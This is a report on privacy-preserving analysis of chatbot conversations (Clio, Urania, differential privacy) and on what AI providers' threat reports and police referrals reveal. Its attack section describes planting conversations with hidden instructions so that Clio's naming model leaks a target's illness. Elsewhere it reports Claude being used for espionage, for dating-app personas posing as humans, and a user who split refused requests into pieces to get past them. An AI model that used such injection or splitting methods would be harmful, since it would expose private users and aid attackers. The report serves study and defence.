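An automated study can still follow individuals. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an earlier OpenAI project, ran classifiers over the conversations of heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and linked the results to each person's survey answers through a user identifier. No employee reviewed the text, but the data set recorded what particular accounts had done.

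### A mathematical guarantee

Clio and OpenAI's system both depend on language models to remove private details, and a model may miss some. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds however badly the model behaves. The analysis includes deliberate randomness, so that its output would be almost as likely if any one conversation were missing. Formally, an analysis *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

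Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

for every pair of data sets *x* and *x′* that differ by one conversation, and for every set *E* of possible outputs. Epsilon (ε) controls how much one conversation can change the odds, and a smaller value protects people better. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, often zero.

Suppose that, without Dana's conversation, there is a 10% chance that the published report will mention sleeping pills. If ε is 0.04 and δ is zero, her conversation can raise that chance to at most about 10.4%, because e^0.04 is about 1.04, so a reader of the report learns almost nothing about her. If ε is 5, the multiplier is about 148, and the formula sets no useful limit in this example. The real leak may be far smaller than the formula permits, but that is not guaranteed.

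Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google built *Urania*, a system like Clio that has this guarantee. Urania also summarises each conversation and clusters the embeddings, but it adds random noise when it places the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and has a model write the cluster's title from the most common ones. For Dana's cluster, these might be "medication", "sleep" and "safety". The model that writes the title never receives her summary, so it cannot repeat the clinic's name even if an earlier step failed to remove it.

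Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio on a public set of conversations and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania recovered.

| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27% |
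| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of the four privacy settings to 300 at the strongest, partly because the noise left some cluster centres far from any actual conversation. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics were lost. Even the "high privacy" setting has a total ε of about 5 once the cluster sizes and keyword list are included, so it loses most of the topics and still provides only a fairly weak privacy guarantee.

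Urania did surprisingly well on another measure. An AI judge that compared the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But when the judge scored them separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, which is poor. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio's title was "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would penalise this kind of mismatch more than the AI judge did.

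By 2026 Google was using Urania on its own customers' data with a much stronger privacy guarantee. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters and kept ε at or below 0.04 for all the published statistics together. Random sampling helped keep ε low, because any given conversation probably wasn't in the analysis. The study also needed less detail than a safety team would want. For example, it reports that nearly 80% of conversations about viral trends involved pictures of people. Noise of this size barely affects a percentage based on many thousands of conversations, though it did prevent precise comparisons of how wordy the prompts were.

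The guarantee covers one conversation, but people usually have many. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, the limit loosens to an ε of up to 4, which allows a multiplier of 55. Liu and colleagues list protecting whole users as an open problem. Researchers are also still trying to improve on the method. *SHIP* (2026) tests five algorithms with strict guarantees, including Urania.

### Attacks on the summaries

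Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy protections by running their privacy auditor on 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. These results look reassuring about accidental leaks, but the tests did not involve anyone trying to make the system leak.

Annamalai and colleagues tried that on a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Suppose an acquaintance of Dana's knows her age, her sex and one of her symptoms, and wants to know what illness she has. The acquaintance opens several accounts and sends Claude messages about a patient with the same details, along with hidden instructions to the models inside Clio. If the attack works, Clio puts these messages in the same cluster as Dana's real one, and the instructions cause the naming model to include her illness in the cluster's description.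 If the minimum cluster size is 50, the acquaintance plants 49 messages, so that the cluster survives only if Dana's conversation is in it.

The team hid 100 artificial medical conversations, one at a time, among 1,000 real ones from WildChat. An attacker who knew one symptom and used an AI model to interpret the results named the right disease in 39% of cases when Clio ran on Claude models, and in 81% when it ran on Qwen, a Chinese model family. Guessing from the known details alone was right in 22% of cases. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a matching cluster appeared, got an answer for 17% of the targets on Claude and was right every time. The attack is therefore more serious than it seems from the average success rate, because a blackmailer needs to know which answers to believe.

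Larger samples gave better protection. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version of the attack worked on 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure is only two people out of 100, but the attacker was right about both.

Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's privacy auditor 163 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, and it rated none of them unacceptable. More than half got the top score of 5, because the auditor treated age, sex and illness as general information. This weakens Tamkin and colleagues' earlier finding that no private information reached the final descriptions, because they had used the same kind of auditor to establish it.

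After Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter access to Clio. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic argues that planting conversations is possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It publishes a sample's dates only after the study, draws the sample from a very large volume of traffic, and has staff check every description before release. It also gave a privacy team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results. The team could not identify anyone, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

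Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit left out the attacker they worry about most, an outside researcher or a researcher's acquaintance who knows how a study works and plants conversations tailored to it. They also developed a stealthier attack that hides the disease in an innocent-looking request for an essay about it, which a human checker could easily approve.

Random sampling makes the attack harder, as some invented numbers show. If Anthropic drew 250,000 conversations from 100 million, the attacker would have to plant about 20,000 messages for 49 to reach the sample, and Dana's conversation would have only a one in 400 chance of being there. Someone with a grudge against one person would therefore be unlikely to succeed. The protection disappears if a provider analyses all its traffic, and it would do less to deter an attacker willing to expose anybody.

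Differential privacy addresses the cause of the problem by limiting the effect of Dana's conversation, whatever the attacker plants around it. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their method on Urania with an ε of 25, the share of the cautious attacker's answers that were right fell from 100% to 48% on Claude models and to 15% on Google's Gemma. With an ε of 50, it was 65% or more on three of the four model families tested. Both ε values give much weaker protection than a real deployment would normally use. OpenAI's fixed labels also offer some protection because there is no free text for an attacker to manipulate, but Annamalai and colleagues point out, without having tested it, that fake accounts could still help a small group reach the 100-user minimum.

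### What stays out of view

A minimum cluster size protects Dana by hiding anything rare, including some of the worst dangers. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 of a provider's billion users were planning an attack. A random sample of one million users would include about one of them. Even an analysis of all billion users might scatter the planners across clusters about chemistry, maps and personal grievances. The safety version of Clio has no minimum size, so it can detect a small network, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't work for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A provider still needs classifiers that examine each conversation to find such a case.

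Coded language causes a different problem. If a drug gang writes "concert tickets" when it means pills, the summary will be about concert tickets, and the embedding will be close to those of conversations about real ticket sales. The provider may still detect the gang if its accounts all structure their requests in the same unusual way, as the sexual role-play network's did. Someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and sends them to several companies' models is much harder to detect.

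Providers also leave many conversations out. Anthropic's published studies cover consumer accounts but not business customers, although its safety runs include some API traffic. Both the studies and the safety runs exclude certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations with zero data retention. OpenAI's ChatGPT study left out business accounts, people under 18 and anyone who wasn't logged in, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. A worrying trend among teenagers, or among patients using a hospital's own chatbot, could grow for months without appearing in either company's published figures.

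Privacy rules can remove useful detail even from the conversations a provider analyses. In 2024 Clio did not support analysis by location, so it could have shown that questions about mixing sleep medicines were rising, but not whether they came from one city. None of these systems can show whether Dana went on to take the second pill.

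## What usage data has revealed about dangerous uses

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that AI providers will keep gaining a view of threats that even governments lack. The cases providers have published allow a rough test of this claim, based on when the provider had the evidence, whether anyone else had already noticed, and how long the news took to reach people who could use it. Most of these cases come from threat reports, in which providers describe misuse they found and stopped.

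### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group had built software that used Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state. The group tried about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack.

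Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. The public learned of the campaign on November 13, about two months after the first detection.

This case supports the claim better than most. A victim might have noticed a break-in on its own network but could hardly have known that the same group was attacking some thirty organisations, or that an AI model was carrying out most of the work. The public warning also came fairly early. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the same method among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. But Anthropic did not detect the campaign in time to prevent every breach, and it has not said whether any of the victims had already raised the alarm.

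In a later espionage case, Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking group had used Claude in attacks on more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine's government or with military drones. Microsoft's security researchers had described one of the group's methods, which involved hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report appeared.

### Propaganda and fraud

People who run propaganda campaigns also use chatbots for office work, which can reveal more about the campaigns than their posts do. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report, which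 suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag from the status report and found some of the posts. Hardly anyone had seen them. The campaign's most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and none of its YouTube videos had more than four. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, months before OpenAI told the public about the campaign.

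OpenAI could add details of the programme behind the posts that the platforms probably couldn't see. The user's reports described hundreds of staff and more than 100 tactics for harassing critics of the Chinese government. Voice of America's Chinese service had already reported in October 2023 on one of the operations, which spread fake obituaries for a living dissident.

The February report also covers two scams that very probably originated in Cambodia. In one, a fake dating service lured Indonesian men into paying for a series of "missions". The scammers' messages suggested that they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. In the other, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier frauds. The FBI had already published a warning about that scam on August 13, 2025.

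In April 2026, Anthropic found a larger dating fraud, which became public in September. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude personas pretending to be human. In two weeks, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic concedes that no single exchange revealed the deception.

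OpenAI disclosed its most serious influence case so far on October 8, 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operatives also forged documents and presented them as leaks, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

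OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread, and the Russian operation was the first in Category 5 that it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operatives had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Fact-checkers had therefore seen the false stories before OpenAI published anything, but nobody had attributed the campaigns to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

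The same report exposed seven fake journalists whose operators appeared to be in Iran. They had placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI did not identify the publications, so their readers cannot easily find out which articles to distrust.

### Distress and distorted judgment

Some dangers involve no offender. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of suicidal planning. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users the company reported that month. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

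Before OpenAI published its estimate, others already knew that people in danger were confiding in chatbots. Two months earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. Health surveys had also for many years counted people with suicidal plans. The estimate indicated roughly how many of them were telling a chatbot, which neither the surveys nor the lawsuit could have shown. OpenAI also used its findings to change how the model responds. But a single worldwide percentage is of little use to a health service that wants to know whether the numbers are rising in its own area.

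Anthropic's closest equivalent is *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues. It searched about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for those in which Claude might weaken a user's judgment. Claude might, for example, confirm a user's false belief that someone is persecuting them, or write a message to a partner that the user sends unchanged and later regrets.

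| Possible harm | Share of conversations with severe potential |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions out of line with the user's own values | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder forms appeared in roughly one conversation in 50 to 70. Sharma and colleagues also found that the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and that users tended to rate these conversations higher than others. A provider that relied on complaints or ratings would therefore have missed much of it.

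These rates describe potential harm, since the researchers could not see what happened to users outside the conversations. They are also sensitive to small errors. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, those mistakes would make up 60% of a reported rate of 1 in 6,000. The rates are more useful for tracking trends, provided the method stays the same, than for counting people harmed.

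### Biology and weapons research

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published such evidence from its own platform before.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days. Later material suggested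 that the research had gone beyond a proposal.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu viruses that had adapted to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models had pushed the researcher towards its weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help. The work in the two toxin cases went largely unimpeded because Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, and those researchers were working on new compounds that might also become medicines.

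None of this shows that anyone was building a weapon. The same experiments can lead to a vaccine, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It examined 30 days of activity from what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The scientists' colleagues and funders presumably already knew about the work. Anthropic's information would be new mainly to foreign governments, which would still have to work out what the research was for.

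Usage data can give much clearer evidence about conventional weapons. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed. An outside investigator would be very unlikely to learn a test's result so quickly. Governments and United Nations panels have usually uncovered secret weapons programmes by piecing together recovered hardware and public sources.

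### Who knew first

Putting the dates side by side gives a mixed picture.

| Finding | When the provider had evidence | When it told the public | Who else already knew something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign | Mid-September 2025 | November 13, 2025 | Possibly some victims |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Mid-October 2025 | February 2026 | Social media platforms |
| Fake lawyers | No date given | February 2026 | The FBI, by August 2025 |
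| Dating apps | April 2026 | September 10, 2026 | Possibly some suspicious users |
| Research on a mosquito-borne virus | May 2026 | September 10, 2026 | The scientists' colleagues and funders |
| Users with possible suicidal plans | By October 2025 | October 2025 | Families and health services |

Providers have the clearest lead when offenders write down their plans, failures or the way their organisation works. That lead is much smaller once a campaign reaches its targets, because victims complain and platforms remove accounts. The dates sometimes overstate the lead too. ChatGPT received the request about Takaichi in mid-October, but an employee may not have read it then.

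In the cases with known dates, providers published two to about five months after their first evidence. Some of that time is useful. If Anthropic had announced the espionage campaign on the first day, the attackers could have changed their methods before anyone had mapped the operation. A delay matters less when the people at risk have already received a private warning.

### How a finding leaves the company

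**Notifying victims** is the most direct route. Anthropic notified targets of the Chinese campaign and worked with victims of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. But a provider can warn only the people it can identify. One suspected affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, who might have to rely on the company to tell them. Anthropic's account of the dating apps describes sharing information with other AI companies and with Apple and Google, but mentions no message to the 25,000 people who had talked to the personas. The studio probably had their contact details but had no reason to help.

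**Briefings to security agencies and police** can include names and account records that a provider would not publish. In most of its cases, Anthropic refers only to "authorities" or to "public- and private-sector partners", without naming an agency or a country, so outsiders cannot tell whether the right agency received the information or acted on it. In the virus case, the operator quickly returned, which shows that a ban and a briefing together may achieve little when the offender is in a country beyond the authorities' reach.

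**Information sharing between rival companies** matters because offenders often use several models. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third model to make pictures. Anthropic gave each provider the details relevant to it. The companies also have a standing channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They do so privately, which makes it easier to be frank but prevents outsiders from judging how much they share. Companies outside the Forum, including most developers of open models, may receive none of this information.

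**Public threat reports** reach everyone else, including small companies that no agency would think to brief. The better ones include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as web domains and internet addresses, that a company can look for in its own records. But a public report has to leave out much of what makes a private warning useful. In the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques, partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong. That is reasonable, but it means a research funder can't check whether it is paying for one of the projects.

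### Selection, verification and publicity

Providers decide which cases the public hears about. Anthropic describes its September cases as the "most notable and novel" rather than as typical misuse. The full number is much larger, and a separate Anthropic study drew on 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A reader who knew only the threat reports would probably overestimate the share of misuse by spies and underestimate the share by ordinary criminals. A company could also leave out cases that embarrass it or involve an important customer without anyone outside knowing.

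OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) illustrates how a company's choice of what to report can suit its interests. It describes two separate groups of ChatGPT accounts linked to China. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and had links to a network on X that spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data. OpenAI needs data centres, and many Americans oppose them for reasons that have nothing to do with China. A month before the report, the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, had said that hostility to data centres was not "organic", according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*. The report could lend weight to his view, even though the accounts had almost no audience.

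The disinformation researcher Darren Linvill told the same outlet that he doubted China would use OpenAI's own product if it were serious about influencing the debate. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* says in its headline that the operation "achieved basically nothing". OpenAI had largely conceded this, reporting that neither group appeared to have gained much genuine engagement. It called the debate about American AI legitimate and argued that the cases mattered because they showed which messages Chinese operators were trying out. OpenAI's candour about the small audience makes the facts more believable, but it doesn't explain why these cases deserved their own report.

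Verification is harder, because only the provider has the conversations and privacy rules usually prevent it from sharing them. After Anthropic's September report, The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Outsiders had no usage records they could have used to catch even a plain mistake in the espionage report. The first version put the attack's speed at thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

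Outsiders can check some claims. In August 2026, OpenAI accused the International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli think tank, of being a Russian front. Reporters at Fortune (2026) then contacted people listed as authors on the institute's website. One had not known that the site was using her name, and other listed authors had died before the institute existed. Archived copies showed that the site had published nothing before October 2025. The institute insisted that it was a legitimate think tank. Fortune's findings support OpenAI's description of the website but do not establish who was behind it. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI's reading of its own records for that.

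Security specialists criticised the November 2025 espionage report for omitting indicators of compromise, which would have let other companies look for the same attackers. The September 2026 report improves on this by including them for several cases, among them the dating apps. Indicators help much less with the biology cases, where the evidence is almost entirely in the conversations.

Threat reports are also advertising. When a company reveals that spies want its model, it also tells customers that the model is powerful. In the espionage report, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it "crucial for cyber defense", and mentioned that its own investigators had used Claude extensively. The September report ends its biology section by recommending data retention and special access programmes for trusted users, both of which Anthropic was already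 pursuing. Another part of the report accuses Chinese competitors of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models, which may be true and important but is also a commercial grievance.

However, the reports also contain much that is unflattering to the companies that published them. Anthropic admits that Claude kept up its dating persona even when people disclosed serious illness. It also describes an Iranian user whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten, but who got further by splitting the work into smaller pieces. Such admissions are fairly good evidence that a company is not simply making its safeguards look effective. The company could still have exaggerated the danger, since helping with serious attacks makes a model sound capable.

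### Offenders who move out of view

All these findings come from people who chose to use a large provider's model, and many offenders have alternatives. Publicly available attack software now gives anyone who downloads it much of the machinery behind the Chinese espionage campaign, according to Anthropic, and can automate each step of an attack. Criminals also trade in access to commercial models. They search public code, mobile apps and websites for the keys that businesses use to pay for API access, and often sell them through brokers to fraudulent resellers. A reseller uses each stolen key until its allowance runs out, then switches to another.

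When access is resold, the provider can still see the conversations but gets a false idea of who is having them. One reseller account in Anthropic's biology cases served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. An analyst who treated the account as one person would have seen a baffling mixture of interests. Stolen keys cause similar confusion. A single French-speaking attacker used them to run a month-long campaign against European political organisations, and the attacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' real owners. In such a case, the provider may first suspect an owner whose key was stolen.

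The Chinese harassment programme in OpenAI's February report relied partly on open models running on its own computers, where no provider could monitor them. The virus researchers' platform used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Trends in providers' figures are therefore hard to interpret, because a fall in detected misuse could mean that safeguards are working or that offenders have moved elsewhere.

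Many offenders nevertheless keep returning to the large providers, presumably because their models are better. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while trying, unsuccessfully, to obtain an unreleased version of Claude. Others need a strong model only while they are building something. A consultant who was probably working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the finished system, which ran on local models.

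## When a user may be about to hurt someone

A provider that finds a threat to kill someone may have to decide the same day whether to tell the police, whereas it can spend weeks mapping a spy ring. It usually knows nothing about the user beyond the account and the conversations. In the best-known case, OpenAI banned the user but did not call the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

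### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a British Columbia resident who had spent several days describing scenes of gun violence. Staff reviewed whether she had broken OpenAI's rules, and the company banned her account, but staff disagreed about whether to report her to the police.

About a dozen employees discussed her messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The managers decided not to. A spokeswoman later said that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and that the case did not meet that standard. The employees who wanted to call the police had seen signs of "an imminent risk of serious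 harm to others", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). Both sides applied almost the same test to the same messages, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about how much the messages proved.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then drove to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed an education assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 before killing herself. She also injured 27 people. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the attack. When the police released her name, the company found her second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed, and told the RCMP about that too.

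Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and reports from other outlets made the ban public about ten days after the shooting. Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to a meeting on February 24. Two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its current criteria. She promised direct contacts with Canadian police forces, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated flags for violence are. Solomon said the commitments "do not go far enough".

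OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter dated April 23. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The letter did not mention that employees had wanted to call the police.

Nobody can say whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The RCMP might have visited her, found no grounds to act and closed the file. Outsiders can't properly judge the managers' decision because the conversations remain unpublished. Eby did not ask what they contained, to avoid compromising the police investigation. OpenAI also could not see other warning signs, such as the mass shooting in a shopping mall that Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated on the gaming platform Roblox.

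### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police is worded much as it was in 2025. The main change is in what evidence can meet it.

| | Before the change | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published test | "An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| Target, means and timing of an attack | Apparently carried more weight | The user need not have mentioned them |
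| Who helps with difficult cases | Reviewers trained on OpenAI's rules | Mental health and behavioural experts as well |
| Van Rootselaar's first account | Banned | Banned and referred, according to OpenAI |

TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* has the older wording. The newer wording, in OpenAI's April description of its procedure, drops "serious" and "physical", though this may be loose drafting, since the April text also includes the phrase "serious, real-world harm".

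OpenAI's referral standard still uses the word "imminent", which fits Tumbler Ridge badly because eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. If OpenAI would now refer that account, it must be using "imminent" to mean something like "could happen at any time", which is a much looser test than "about to happen". The looser test may well be sensible, because a provider usually loses sight of a user after a ban and can't wait to see whether the danger gets closer. But it also means referring more people whose messages resemble Van Rootselaar's and who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI has not said how many other accounts it banned in 2025 would now qualify.

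The date of the change matters too. The Next Web describes the lower threshold as a response to the shooting, but O'Leary wrote on February 26 that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine its criteria "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before February 10, OpenAI had both a record of Van Rootselaar's ban and a rule under which it would have reported her, but it either did not review its old cases or did not reach hers. Reviewing past bans whenever the threshold changes would be tedious, but the list would be short and limited to people whom OpenAI's own staff had once found alarming.

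### Referrals that reached the police

In a Florida case from spring 2026, a referral worked roughly as supporters of referrals hope. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of reporting by USA Today, describes a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst who began confiding in ChatGPT in March after a six-month relationship ended. He wrote about his ex-girlfriend's habits and the places she went, then about raping and killing her, and said he would do it before the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, and an officer who read them saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

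Deputies checked on the man's 21-year-old ex-girlfriend. She had been frightened enough to end the relationship by phone, and she had kept screenshots of abusive messages he had sent from a series of app-generated numbers, so the police could compare what he told ChatGPT with what he was doing. They arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written death threats and unlawful use of a phone. Under the plea agreement, he received eight years' probation, with no prison time and no felony conviction.

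OpenAI has also pointed to a case in Brazil in which the evidence is more disputed. According to Rijo, the authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation.

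The officer in Florida also received only the user's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could change the meaning of those messages by showing that the user had set up a story ten messages earlier, or that the chatbot had suggested the most alarming details itself. The ex-girlfriend's screenshots made up for some of what was missing, but many cases will have no second source.

Anthropic's first known referral to the police concerned a Claude user who, in August 2026, claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) draws on the San Francisco Standard's account of the police report. The user wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic contacted the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned him. He told the newspaper he had been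 joking, and the police had not arrested him by September 4. Anthropic's spokesperson said that its process had worked as intended, but more than three days is a long delay when a user may be about to shoot someone.

Early on September 26, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the following night she wrote that she had a new gun. Claude's monitoring flagged the messages, staff read them, and Anthropic reported her, according to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). Deputies arrested her at home without incident. On September 30, prosecutors charged her with a felony under a Florida law against written threats of a mass shooting. She said she used AI like a "diary". She was apparently unaware that employees could read her messages (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to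 the Police*).

A third referral led to no charges. On November 24, a man in his 40s in Namyangju, South Korea, told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by courier. Anthropic told the FBI, which told the Korean police, who traced him through his IP address, according to *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times). Officers went to his home on December 2, with a tactical unit standing by. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that they were checking for explosives and "other hazardous materials". They found none. The man said he had disliked one of Claude's answers and had made an angry joke, and the police opened no formal case.

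A harmless user and a dangerous one would both tell a police officer at the door, "I was joking." That explanation is weak evidence that the user is harmless unless something else supports it, such as a search that finds no weapon.

Two of the three Anthropic cases involve threats against Anthropic. There are innocent reasons for this. A threat against the provider has an obvious target, and newspapers like such stories. Brinsa also notes that days after the August messages, security guards in Anthropic's lobby stopped a man who said an executive would be killed, so the staff had good reason to be nervous. Still, the company is both judge and possible victim in these cases, and it would be worth knowing whether a threat against a stranger's workplace gets equally quick attention.

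### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. Referrals are now routine at the largest provider, but the public can tell little from the figure about whether they are good ones. Besides the outcomes discussed earlier, OpenAI did not disclose the countries or agencies involved, the share of cases with a specific intended victim, or a figure for any previous quarter. Rijo notes that the company supported its claim about disrupting violent plots with links to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

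Without an earlier figure, nobody can tell how much the lower threshold affected referrals. If OpenAI made 20 referrals in the same quarter of 2025, the new criteria have changed its practice a lot, but if it made 180, they have had little effect and the growth might come from having more users.

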